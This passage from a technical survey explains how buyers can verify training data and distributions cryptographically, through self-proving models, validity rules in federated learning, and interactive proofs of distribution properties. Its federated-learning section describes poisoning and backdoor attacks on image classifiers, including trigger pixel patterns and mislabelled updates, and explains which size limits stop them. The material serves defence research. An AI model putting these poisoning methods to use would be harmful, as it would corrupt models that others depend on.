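*Senate* (2020) lets organisations query their combined databases without pooling them. It stays secure even if all but one of the participants cheat, but it cannot control what data they enter. Participants can add tests to a query, such as checking that a value lies in a permitted range. Senate also does not require a participant to use the same dataset from one query to the next. Commitments could enforce that, but a participant could commit to false data and use them consistently.

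### When answers are easy to check

The last step of the four-step argument at the start assumes that someone who cannot compute $f$ cannot check its values either, which is wrong for some functions. As with the signing key described earlier, the prime factors of a large number can be hard to find but easy to check. For instance, multiplying 89 by 97 confirms that they are the factors of 8,633. A seller with a hidden dataset of large numbers and their factors could prove that every entry is right.

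A proof of correct labels therefore requires only a checker, a program $V(z, y, \pi)$ that takes an input $z$, a proposed answer $y$ and supporting evidence $\pi$. The checker must accept every correct answer when given the right evidence, and reject every wrong answer regardless of the evidence.

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained models to supply such evidence. Their test case was the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 212 and 159 it is 53, and the evidence is the pair of multipliers $1$ and $-1$. The checker confirms that

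$$1 \times 212 + (-1) \times 159 = 53$$

and that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 53 and cannot be larger. A false claim always fails. If the model answered 1, which does divide both numbers, it would need multipliers that make the left-hand side equal 1. No such multipliers exist, because every whole-number combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

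They used a small language model with 6.3 million weights and numbers up to 10,000. Training it on answers alone made it accurate but gave it no way to prove anything, so they tried three ways of teaching it to add the multipliers:

| Training data or method | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Answers and multipliers | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewarding proofs that the checker accepted | 98.9% | 78.3% |
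| Answers, multipliers and the steps for finding them | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Of every 1,000 answers from the last model, the checker accepts about 960, all of them correct. It rejects the 14 or so wrong answers and about 26 correct ones for which the model gave bad multipliers. The model's accuracy of 98.6% is only an average, whereas the checker tests each answer individually.

The two-worlds argument does not apply here, because 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 in every possible world. But someone has to write the checker, and Amit and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for this one function. For fractures, the evidence could be an outline drawn around the break. Nobody can write a program that always tells a good outline from a bad one, because it would have to recognise fractures without error.

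Mathematics offers many more checkable answers. Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check step by step. Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as a kind of self-proving model. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) cites zkPi, a 2024 system by Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh that proves Lean theorems in zero knowledge, so the proofs can stay hidden. A seller could use such a system to show that every theorem in a secret dataset is true. But a missing proof would not show that a statement is false, because the statement might be true but hard to prove.

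Code can be checked in the same way if it comes with a formal specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. Passing a set of tests is weaker evidence, because the program may fail on inputs that the tests leave out. A machine-checked proof covers all inputs, but it shows only that the program meets the specification as written. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

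People sometimes train a model on a function they can already compute, such as the greatest common divisor, which Euclid's algorithm finds quickly. A more practical case is a company that wants a fast imitation of a slow program. Because the program is known, the company can prove that its labels match the program's output.

A dataset may be unrepresentative even if every label is correct. One way to build a checkable dataset is to choose the answers first and construct questions to fit them. Amit and colleagues warn that this biases the examples, so a model may learn how the generator builds its questions instead of how to solve them. A seller can prove that 100,000 factorisations are correct without showing that the factored numbers resemble those a buyer will want to factor.

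### When part of the function is known

People often know something about $f$ without being able to compute it. For instance, flipping an X-ray from left to right doesn't change whether it shows a fracture. The seller could prove that its dataset never gives an X-ray and its mirror image different labels. If radiologists also agreed that a gap of more than 3 millimetres in the shaft of a bone always means a fracture, the seller could prove that every X-ray with a recorded gap of that size has the label "fracture". This proof wouldn't cover smaller gaps, and it would rely on the recorded widths being right.

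Each piece of knowledge like this rules out some possible worlds. The hospital can now rule out worlds in which wide gaps are harmless, but it still cannot tell fractures from growth plates. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) considers computations that query an oracle, a source of answers such as human judgement for which nobody has a program. Such computations can be verified with a single prover if the oracle's answers have a known structure or if the computation can tolerate some wrong answers.

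The original claim that cryptography cannot verify data holds only in a narrower form. If two worlds both fit everything the hospital knows independently of the seller, and the seller could send the same messages in either, then no protocol can let the hospital determine which world it is in. This limit applies to fracture labels until someone supplies a checker or some trusted information. It also applies to whether the seller's cases resemble the hospital's, even for tasks with a perfect checker.

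### Four things to verify instead

A buyer can replace the claim that the data are true with one that a program can check, or it can use information that doesn't come from the seller. The simplest replacement is a validity rule, a public test that every piece of data must pass, such as Senate's range checks. Such a rule can reject a patient's age of 900 but still accept a false label.

A buyer with some samples of its own can also verify a claim about the population distribution, such as the share of X-rays that show hips. With Herman and Rothblum's protocol for such claims, the buyer often needs far fewer samples than it would need to repeat the seller's analysis.

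Another option is to verify where the data came from. *ZKPROV* (2025) assumes that an honest authority authenticates genuine datasets. The provider of a language model can then prove a link between its model and an authorised dataset without revealing the data.

Finally, the buyer can ignore the training data and test the model on fresh trusted samples. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) proposes that a developer publish a certificate with its model, which each user checks against a modest number of their own samples. If the check succeeds, the model is very likely to be valid for that user's cases, even if the developer trained it on data from somewhere else.

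## Checking contributed data against a public rule

A validity rule is a program that reads a piece of submitted data $u$ and returns 1 if the data pass and 0 if they fail. The contributor commits to $u$ and proves, without revealing it, that

$$\mathrm{Valid}(u) = 1.$$

Nobody can write a rule that accepts only true labels, so the designer looks for one that accepts honest data and rejects the most harmful data.

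Much of this work concerns federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. Suppose the 100,000 X-rays are spread across a group of hospitals. The seller's server sends each hospital the current weights. Each hospital trains the model on its own X-rays and sends back an update, which is a list of changes to the weights. The server adds the average update to the model and starts another round.

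Researchers have reconstructed training data from updates, so sharing an update can expose patients. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the sum of the updates but not the individual ones. But this also hides sabotage, such as a hospital multiplying its update by 100 to outweigh all the others.

### Limiting the size of a hidden update

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds a size limit to secure aggregation. The limit can apply to an update's largest entry or to its $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

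Each hospital first rounds the entries of its update to small whole numbers. It then hides each entry $w$ with a random mask $r$ and sends two numbers,

$$(g^w h^r,\; g^r),$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public. The first number is a commitment to $w$. Multiplying several of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their entries, because the exponents add up. The hospitals generate their masks through an exchange that later lets the server learn the total of the masks, but no single one.

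Here is a round with one entry per hospital, using $g = 2$, $h = 3$ and arithmetic modulo 23:

| Hospital | Entry $w$ | Mask $r$ | $2^w \cdot 3^r$ | $2^r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum or product | 9 | 9 | 16 | 6 |

The server sees only the last two columns. It multiplies the commitments to get 16 and recovers the total mask, 9. It then checks that $2^9$ equals 6, the product of the last column. This check would fail if a hospital had used one mask in the exchange and another in its commitment. The server divides 16 by $3^9$ to remove the masks, which gives 6, and tries powers of 2 until it finds that $2^9 = 6$, so the entries add up to 9. Finding an exponent is usually infeasible with numbers of realistic size, but here the sum is small enough to search for.

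Each hospital must also prove that its update is within the limit $B$. For a hidden update $w$ with masks $r$ and commitments $c$, the relation is

$$c = (g^w h^r,\; g^r) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert w \rVert < B.$$

To limit the largest entry, the hospital gives a range proof for every entry. A range proof can work by writing the number in binary. Any number that fits in four binary digits, such as 13 (1101), must be below 16. The proof shows that the hidden digits represent the committed number and that each digit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1) = 0$, which is true only of 0 and 1.

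To limit the $L_2$ norm, the hospital also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to less than $B^2$. It must still provide the range proofs, because otherwise it could choose an entry so large that the sum wraps around the modulus and falls below $B^2$.

If a proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the hospital. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) argue in *EIFFeL* that the server can only abandon the round instead, because the masks cancel only when every update is included. But the underlying protocol can reconstruct the masks of clients that drop out, so a server that checks the proofs before unmasking could presumably treat a rejected hospital as a dropout.

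For an update with 262,000 entries, the range proofs took a client 154 seconds. Lycklama and colleagues reduced this to 9 seconds by having the server check a random sample of entries, chosen after the client has committed. If 0.5% of the entries exceed the limit, the chance that a sample of about 3,700 misses them all is one in 100 million. An attack that needs fewer oversized entries could still go undetected. Sampling also doesn't work for the $L_2$ norm, because a single unchecked entry could make the sum wrap around.

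### A mislabelled batch inside the limit

Suppose the classifier has two weights, both zero, and gives every X-ray a 50% chance of showing a fracture. One training step on an X-ray with measurements $z$ changes the weights by

$$0.2\,(y - p)\,z,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 for "fracture" and 0 for "no fracture".

A hospital trains on two X-rays of growth plates, with measurements $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, which sum to $(3, 4)$. With the correct labels, the update is $0.2 \times (-0.5) \times (3, 4) = (-0.3, -0.4)$. If the hospital labels both X-rays "fracture", the update is $(0.3, 0.4)$. Both updates have a norm of 0.5, so any limit on the norm that allows the correct update also allows the false one.

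The limit can still reduce the damage. Suppose there are five hospitals and the limit is 0.6. If the other four have similar X-rays with correct labels, the average update is $(-0.18, -0.24)$, which still moves the model in the right direction. An update of $(3, 4)$ from the dishonest hospital would reverse that direction by making the average $(0.36, 0.48)$, but it would fail the check because its norm is 5.

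Suppose the other four hospitals have no such X-rays and their updates don't change these weights. The average is then $(0.06, 0.08)$, and the model moves a little towards the false label. The dishonest hospital can repeat this in every round without exceeding the limit.

### Which attacks a size limit stops

Lycklama and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on two image collections. One was a set of handwritten digits divided among 3,383 clients, 30 of whom took part in each round. The other was CIFAR-10, which they divided among 100 clients, 40 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to make one particular mistake while staying accurate on everything else.

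Some attacks aimed to make the model misclassify common images, for example by reading a 7 as a 1 or classifying green cars as birds. Without a limit, a single client could teach the model the mistake in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for the digits or 100 for the photographs. An $L_2$ limit stopped this, even when the attacker adapted to it. A client that took part in every round could keep the model making the mistake more than 95% of the time for the digits and more than 80% for the cars. A suitable limit prevented this too, with little loss of accuracy on other images.

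The limit failed when the attacker controlled enough clients. With digits, the attack had almost no effect when 6.6% of the clients in each round were malicious, but it succeeded more than half the time at 26.7%. The limit also failed against persistent attacks on rare images. A single client could make the model classify European-style 7s as 1s with 50% success after 75 rounds, and Southwest Airlines planes as trucks with the same success after 500. Attackers who only changed labels, and otherwise followed the protocol, were at least half as successful as those who could send any update.

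An attacker can also turn a common image into a rare one by adding a small pattern of pixels. This raised the attack's success by more than 85% for the digits and 25% for the photographs. Lycklama and colleagues trace the problem to memorisation. A model has to memorise some rare examples to handle unusual cases well, so it also memorises false ones.

They consider persistent attacks unlikely in practice, because the server picks a few clients at random from a huge pool. To be chosen regularly, an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients, which can mean hundreds of thousands of devices. This argument is weaker for a group of five hospitals that all take part in every round.

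If the limit is too loose, attackers can scale up their updates, and if it is too tight, honest clients have to shrink theirs, which slows training. Honest updates also get smaller as training progresses, so Lycklama and colleagues recommend a moving limit of 1.5 times the median norm. They use the median because a minority of dishonest clients cannot move it very far.

### Rules that compare an update with trusted data

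Roy Chowdhury and colleagues built a system that can enforce any rule made of additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update into shares and gives one to every other client, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. To share the number 7, for example, a client could pick the random line $7 + 3x$ and hand out its values at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$, which are 10, 13, 16 and 19. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the number, but one share alone reveals nothing if the arithmetic is modulo a prime.

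The clients check each other's updates by computing on these shares. The prover encodes all the multiplications in the rule as polynomials $f$, $g$ and $h$ with $f \cdot g = h$, and the other clients test this equation at a random point. Some of the checkers may lie, but there are enough spare shares to correct for false ones. If the third client reports 20 instead of 16, the other three shares still lie on one line, and no other line passes through three of the four points. The system tolerates cheating by a little under a third of the clients. It removes invalid updates from the sum, so a single bad client can't stop the training.

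The experiments tested four rules against seven attacks on four image collections, with 100 clients in each round. Ten clients were malicious in most tests, and five were malicious when the attack planted a particular mistake in the model. One rule limited the norm of each update, and the others compared each update with a reference, such as an update computed from 10,000 trusted images. With handwritten digits, the model became as accurate as one trained without an attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 7% because each update had to be compressed from 273,000 numbers to 10,000 before it was checked.

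Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, have each client compute its own weight in the average and prove the calculation. The weight depends on how closely the direction of the client's update $g$ matches that of a reference update $g^*$, computed from a small trusted dataset:

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{g^* \cdot g}{\lVert g^* \rVert\, \lVert g \rVert}\right).$$

If the trusted data include growth plates with correct labels, this rule catches the mislabelled batch. The reference is $(-0.3, -0.4)$ and the false update $(0.3, 0.4)$ points the opposite way, so its weight is zero. The system needs two servers, one to add up the encrypted updates and one to decrypt the total. If the servers colluded, they could read every hospital's update.

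The rule can only catch mistakes that the trusted data cover. Suppose one model parameter responds to ordinary fractures and another to growth plates, and the trusted data contain no growth plates. The reference might be $(0.5, 0)$. A hospital with correct labels sends $(0.4, -0.3)$, while one that marks growth plates as fractures sends $(0.4, 0.3)$. The rule gives both updates a weight of 0.8.

| Source of the figures | Rule | Weights in the model | Clients | Time per round |
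|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lycklama and colleagues | Limit on each entry, sampled | 19,000 | 48 | 20 seconds |
| Lycklama and colleagues | Limit on each entry, sampled | 273,000 | 48 | 131 seconds |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Any of the four rules | 60,000, compressed to 1,000 | 100 | 2.4 seconds |
| Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Any of the four rules | 273,000, compressed to 10,000 | 100 | 20.5 seconds |
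| Fan and colleagues | Similarity to a trusted update | 19,000 | Not stated | 38 seconds |

Lycklama and colleagues report that secure aggregation without any checks took 2 seconds for the smallest model and 21 seconds for the one with 273,000 weights. With the proofs, each client sent 24 times as much data.

Fan and colleagues report that their system took 38 seconds, compared with 3,224 seconds for a version in which the server does all the work on encrypted data. They also report a gain over the 2021 size limits, but they compare against the slower versions, which took 122 and 131 seconds. The faster versions in the same 2021 tests took 20 and 26 seconds. Fan and colleagues measured only time and bandwidth, not how well the system resists attacks.

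### Agreement among labellers

A rule can also require several people to agree on a label. For example, three radiologists could read each X-ray, and the seller could then commit to their answers and prove that at least two of them match the label in the dataset.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved more elaborate calculations of this kind. In their setting, an aggregator collects answers from many workers and runs a truth inference algorithm, which estimates the correct answers and sometimes each worker's reliability. For answers $v_1, \dots, v_m$, random strings $r_1, \dots, r_m$ and a published result $\hat{y}$, the relation is roughly

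$$c_j = H(v_j, r_j) \text{ for every } j \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y} = \mathrm{Infer}(v_1, \dots, v_m).$$

The proof shows that the aggregator used the workers' committed answers and followed the stated algorithm, so the aggregator can't favour some workers when it sets their pay. The result can still be wrong. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three people estimate the height of the Empire State Building as 381, 383 and 370 metres. The average is 378, but the true height is 381. Better algorithms give less weight to unreliable workers, but Liu and colleagues still assume that most workers are honest.

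Honest workers can also make the same mistake. If three radiologists each misread 10% of X-rays, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%.$$

If all three workers trained on adult patients and mistake the same growth plates for fractures, their majority vote is wrong as often as each worker is. If only two make the mistake, an algorithm that scores workers by their agreement with the majority will lower the score of the one who was right.

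### Randomised reports

Some surveys protect people by having them randomise their own answers. Suppose a hospital group asks its radiologists whether they missed a fracture this month. Each one reports the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4, so no single report proves what the true answer was. To correct for the randomness, the server adds 1.5 to its estimate for every reported "yes" and subtracts 0.5 for every reported "no". On average, an honest radiologist then adds 1 to the estimate if the true answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no".

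This correction gives extra influence to anyone who ignores the randomisation. For a radiologist whose true answer is "no":

| Behaviour | Average effect on the estimated number of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Follows the protocol honestly | 0 |
| Claims the answer is "yes", then randomises correctly | 1 |
| Claims "yes", and withholds the report if it comes out as "no" | 1.125 |
| Always reports "yes" | 1.5 |

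*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) presents a protocol that prevents the last behaviour. The client first commits to its answer and some random numbers. The server then sends more random numbers. The client computes its report from the answer and both sets of numbers, and proves that it did so correctly. If the server sent its numbers first, the client could try many random numbers of its own until it got the report it wanted.

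Clients can still withhold a report they don't like. An earlier protocol, Vεrity, prevents this by hiding the report from the client, but it needs more than 20 minutes of computation on each side for one yes-or-no answer. The new protocol takes less than half a second per client.

Preventing forged reports makes little difference when there are only two possible answers, but the benefit grows with the number of categories $k$. For the two randomisation methods that Sun and colleagues implemented, attackers can add error proportional to $k$ if they forge reports, and to $\sqrt{k}$ if they can only withhold them. In a simulation with a million clients, 10% of them malicious, and 4,095 categories, forging multiplied the total error by more than 120, while withholding increased it by less than 30%.

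These figures measure error against the answers that clients committed to, even if those answers were false. A radiologist who missed a fracture can lie by committing to "no", randomise that answer correctly and produce a valid proof, and the measured error does not increase. A 2025 protocol by Tariq Bontekoe and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that each client's data have already been authenticated.

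## Verifying a claim about an unknown distribution

A validity rule applies to each contribution separately, so it can't establish whether a whole collection resembles the cases a buyer will encounter. That is a claim about the population distribution $D$. The buyer can check this claim only with its own samples, but the seller can help reduce how many the buyer needs.

Suppose the hospital group codes each X-ray by body part (20 options), age band (10), sex (2), scanner model (50) and diagnosis (50). That makes $N = 10^6$ possible case types, and $D$ assigns a probability to each. The group's patients are a random sample of the country's patients, and the seller has studied a national register with tens of millions of records.

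The hospital can check some claims without the seller's help. If the seller says that 30% of cases are hips, the hospital can count the hips among its own patients. About 385 patients are enough to estimate the share to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however large $N$ is. The seller's help matters for claims that depend on all $N$ probabilities, such as how many case types occur, how evenly the cases are spread among them, or how far the country's mix is from the mix in the training data.

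### Properties and distances

A property $\Pi$ is a set of distributions. "At least 40% of cases are hips", for example, is the set of all distributions that give hips a probability of 0.4 or more. The distance of $D$ from the property is its total variation distance from the closest distribution in the set:

$$d(D, \Pi) = \min_{P \in \Pi} d(D, P).$$

If only 20% of cases are hips, the closest distribution with the property gives hips 20 percentage points more probability, so the distance is 0.2.

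The verifier can't distinguish 40% hips from 39.9999% with a realistic number of samples, so it sets two limits on the distance from $D$ to the property, $\varepsilon_c < \varepsilon_f$. It should accept an honest prover if $D$ is within $\varepsilon_c$ of the property, and reject any prover if $D$ is at least $\varepsilon_f$ away. Between the limits, it may accept or reject. The gap between them is $\rho = \varepsilon_f - \varepsilon_c$. When $\varepsilon_c$ is above zero, this is called tolerant verification. For example, to check a claim that the country's mix is within 0.1 of the training mix, the hospital could set the limits at 0.1 and 0.15.

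### Sending the whole distribution

The simplest protocol comes from Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, who began the study of such proofs. The prover sends a table $Q$ of $N$ probabilities and claims that it describes $D$. The verifier calculates how far $Q$ is from the property, which takes no samples, and then tests whether its own samples fit $Q$. The two results combine through the inequality

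$$d(D, \Pi) \le d(D, Q) + d(Q, \Pi).$$

If $Q$ has the property and is within 0.05 of $D$, then $D$ is within 0.05 of the property. A seller who lies must either send a table without the property or send one that doesn't fit the hospital's samples.

This reduces every property to identity testing, the statistical problem of deciding whether samples from an unknown distribution fit a known one. The verifier can do this by counting collisions, which here are pairs of samples with the same value, not hash collisions.

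Suppose $Q$ is uniform over 10,000 case types, but $D$ is uniform over only 5,000 of them. Two random samples match with probability 1/10,000 under $Q$ and 1/5,000 under $D$.

| Samples | Pairs | Expected matches under $Q$ | Expected matches under $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 50 | 100 |

With 500 samples, the hospital could reject if it finds 18 or more matches, and it would be right about nine times in ten despite having seen at most a twentieth of the case types. The number of pairs grows as the square of the number of samples, so matches start to appear at around $\sqrt{N}$ samples, which is 100 here. The same effect makes a shared birthday likely in a group of 23 people.

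Smaller differences take more samples. If $D$ is at distance $\varepsilon$ from uniform, two samples match with probability at least $(1 + 4\varepsilon^2)/N$. With $s$ samples there are about $s^2/2$ pairs, so the verifier can expect at least $2\varepsilon^2 s^2/N$ extra matches. The number of matches fluctuates by chance by about $s/\sqrt{2N}$. For the extra matches to stand out from this noise, $s$ must be proportional to

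$$\frac{\sqrt{N}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Counting matches isn't enough when $Q$ is not uniform. In the earlier example, the buyer's mix was 50% hips, 30% wrists and 20% ankles, and the seller's was 20%, 50% and 30%. Two random X-rays from either mix show the same body part with probability 38%, because the mixes have the same three percentages in a different order.

A method by Oded Goldreich solves this by turning any known $Q$ into a uniform distribution. Suppose the seller claims that the buyer has the same mix of body parts as the seller does. The buyer divides 100 numbered tickets among the body parts in proportion to $Q$, then replaces each of its X-rays with a random ticket for the body part it shows.

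| | Hip | Wrist | Ankle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Probability of each ticket if $D = Q$ | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Probability of each ticket under the buyer's real mix | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.67% |

Two tickets would match with probability 1% if the claim were true, but they match with probability 1.56% under the buyer's real mix. The distribution of tickets under the real mix is at distance 0.3 from uniform, the same as the distance between the claimed and real mixes.

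### How much the prover saves

Without a prover, approximating some properties of a distribution over $N$ possible values takes nearly $N$ samples. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) cites a 2011 result by Gregory and Paul Valiant that it takes about $N/\log N$ samples to approximate the number of values that occur, the entropy (a measure of how evenly they are spread) or the distance from the uniform distribution. Rare values cause much of the difficulty, because the hospital can't tell whether a type of case it has never seen is rare or doesn't exist.

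| Possible values $N$ | With a prover, $\sqrt{N}$ | Without a prover, $N/\log N$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1,000 | 72,000 | 72 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1,000,000 | 36 billion | 36,000 |

The table uses natural logarithms and leaves out constants and the factor for accuracy, which can be large. For $\rho = 0.05$, this factor, $1/\rho^2$, is 400, so the hospital would need about 400,000 of its own X-rays for a million case types, four times as many as the seller trained on. The hospital could use coarser codes that record only body part, age band and sex. There would then be 400 types, and the same formula gives 8,000 X-rays.

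### Committing to the distribution

The simple protocol works well for a million case types, because at eight bytes per probability the table takes up only 8 megabytes. For $10^{12}$ types it would take up 8 terabytes, and the verifier would have to read all of it. Herman and Rothblum's 2025 protocol avoids this by having the prover commit to $Q$ and reveal only the entries the verifier needs.

The verifier can't simply ask for the probability of each case type in its sample. A dishonest prover could adapt each answer to the earlier questions, and its probabilities might not add up to 1, as they must in any distribution.

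The prover instead builds a hash tree, a version of the Merkle tree that also adds up probabilities. Each leaf holds the probability of one value. Each node above holds the sum of the two probabilities below it, and a hash of everything in those two nodes. For a $Q$ with four body parts, the probabilities are:

| Level | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| Root | 1.0 |
| Middle | 0.7 (hip and wrist), 0.3 (ankle and elbow) |
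| Leaves | 0.2 (hip), 0.5 (wrist), 0.2 (ankle), 0.1 (elbow) |

The prover first sends only the root. To reveal the probability of an ankle, it sends the ankle leaf, the elbow leaf and the two middle nodes. The verifier checks the hashes and the sums $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$ and $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$. If the prover can't find hash collisions, it can reveal at most one probability for each value, and these probabilities come from a single distribution fixed by the root. A tree with $10^{12}$ leaves has 40 levels, so each answer contains about 80 nodes, or a few kilobytes.

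The answer also gives the cumulative probability, the total probability of all values up to and including the one requested. For the ankle it is $0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9$. This lets the verifier draw its own random samples from $Q$. It picks a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.83, and asks for the first value whose cumulative probability reaches that number. Here that value is the ankle, because the cumulative probability at the wrist is only 0.7.

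The verifier can now run an identity test. It draws samples from $D$, asks the prover for their probabilities under $Q$, draws samples from $Q$, and rejects if the two distributions don't match. If the test passes, the verifier has what Herman and Rothblum call a verified distribution oracle. It can keep asking about a fixed distribution that is very likely close to $D$ without drawing more samples from $D$. For instance, the hospital can estimate the entropy of $Q$ by drawing values from $Q$, asking for the probability $q$ of each, and averaging $\log(1/q)$.

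### Proving that the committed distribution has the property

Sampling from $Q$ is enough for properties such as entropy, but some properties depend on a calculation over the whole table. For example, the seller might claim that fractures become steadily more common up to some age and steadily less common after it. The verifier can't check this by reading all $10^{12}$ values.

Herman and Rothblum turn $Q$ into a long string in which each symbol stands for an equal share of the probability. With shares of 0.1, the four body parts become

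$$\text{H H W W W W W A A E}.$$

The verifier can look up any symbol in the committed distribution. For the eighth symbol, it asks for the first value whose cumulative probability reaches 0.8, which is again the ankle.

The prover and verifier then run an interactive argument of proximity, a protocol for checking that a long string is close to one that a given program would accept. Here, the program reads the string, reconstructs the probabilities and decides whether they have the property. If $Q$ is far from the property, the string differs in many places from every string that the program accepts, so the verifier can detect this by reading only a few symbols. The full construction first encodes the values so that the encodings of any two different values differ in many positions, which makes distances between strings reflect distances between distributions.

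This last step relies on probabilistically checkable proofs, which a verifier can check by reading a few random places. Producing them adds considerably to the prover's work. The verified distribution oracle doesn't need them, so the prover does much less work when the verifier can check a property by sampling from $Q$.

### The theorem

The theorem covers any property for which a program, given the full table of $N$ probabilities, can approximate the distance to within $\rho$ in time polynomial in $N$. It assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist and that $\rho$ is greater than $1/\sqrt{N}$. There is then a protocol of four messages with two guarantees:

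- If $d(D, \Pi) \le \varepsilon_c$ and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts except with negligible probability.
- If $d(D, \Pi) \ge \varepsilon_f$, no prover limited to polynomial time can make the verifier accept with more than negligible probability.

In outline, the verifier sends a hash function, the prover sends its commitment, the verifier sends its samples and questions, and the prover answers them. The costs, without logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the security level, are:

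| | Verifier | Honest prover |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from $D$ | $\sqrt{N}/\rho^2$ | $N$ times a power of $1/\rho$ |
| Running time | $\sqrt{N}/\rho^2$ | Polynomial in $N$ |

The total length of the messages is also about $\sqrt{N}/\rho^2$.

The protocol is an argument in the technical sense, meaning that it is sound only against a seller with limited computing power. A seller who could find hash collisions could reveal whatever probabilities fit the hospital's samples.

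The prover needs so many samples because it has to know $D$ accurately. An honest seller who has studied only foreign hospitals would send a $Q$ that fails the identity test. For entropy and similar properties, no protocol could greatly reduce the number of samples the prover needs. A hospital with enough data could run both the prover and the verifier itself, so the two together need at least as many samples as the best test without a prover.

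The theorem also covers some properties that are hard to compute, if the prover has evidence that makes the answer easy to check. For example, a prover who holds the decryption keys could prove a property of encrypted records.

### How the protocols developed

Chiesa and Gur's protocol already needed only about $\sqrt{N}$ samples for any property, so later work focused on shortening the messages and reducing the computation on each side. The first improvements applied to label-invariant properties, which stay the same if the values are renamed. Entropy and the number of case types are label-invariant, but the share of hips is not, because it depends on which case types are hips.

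In *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2023), the verifier hides its samples among decoys. For each item on a list, it flips a coin and draws either from $D$ or uniformly from all $N$ values. It sends the list without revealing the coin flips, and the prover labels every item with its approximate probability under $D$. A value with probability $3/N$ should come from $D$ three times as often as from the decoys, so false labels tend to give the wrong ratio. A prover could try to correct the ratio by giving common and rare values the same label, but then the number of pairs of identical items would be wrong.

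| Protocol | Properties | Verifier's samples | Message length | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiesa and Gur, 2017 | Any | $\sqrt{N}$ | $N$ | The verifier reads the whole table |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2022 | Label-invariant | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\sqrt{N}$ | The prover's running time exceeds any power of $N$ |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2023 | Label-invariant | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\sqrt{N}$ | Excludes properties that depend on the values' names |
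| Herman and Rothblum, 2024 | Those that a shallow circuit or a program with little memory can decide | $N^{18/19}$ | $N^{37/38}$ | Saves very little |
| Herman and Rothblum, 2025 | Those that a polynomial-time program can approximate | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\sqrt{N}$ | Relies on hash functions |

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the cost of accuracy. The first four protocols are secure even against provers with unlimited computing power.

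*Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) gave the fourth protocol, the first with short messages to go beyond label-invariant properties. Ignoring other factors, it needs $N^{18/19}$ samples, which is about 230 billion for $N = 10^{12}$, while $N/\log N$ gives 36 billion without a prover. The protocol needs fewer samples only when $N$ exceeds about $10^{36}$. Accepting a standard assumption about hash functions therefore greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

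In the 2025 protocol, the verifier has to send its samples to the prover. The Fiat–Shamir transform works only when the verifier's messages are purely random, so the seller can't use it to publish one proof for all buyers and has to run the protocol with each buyer separately. It is an open question whether a version with purely random verifier messages exists.

### Why more proof cannot replace samples

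Chiesa and Gur proved that even verifying that a distribution over $N$ case types is uniform takes about $\sqrt{N}$ samples, no matter how long the proof is. Suppose that in world A, all million case types are equally likely. In world B, half a million types chosen at random are equally likely and the rest never occur. A dishonest prover in world B can pretend to be an honest prover in world A.

If the hospital draws 100 samples, the chance of a matching pair is about 0.5% in world A and 1% in world B. If no pair matches, the samples are 100 different random case types in either world, so, as with the growth plates, the hospital's chance of accepting can differ between the worlds by at most about 1%. The same limit applies to claims about entropy and the number of case types that occur, because the two worlds differ in these too. Herman and Rothblum note that the limit holds for arguments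 as well as proofs and becomes $\sqrt{N}/\rho^2$ when accuracy is included.

*Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2025) calls this requirement "deeply unrealistic" for data sales, since each customer would already need to have a considerable part of what it wants to buy. The paper also objects that the existing protocols reveal too much about the seller's data, including how many values occur with each frequency.

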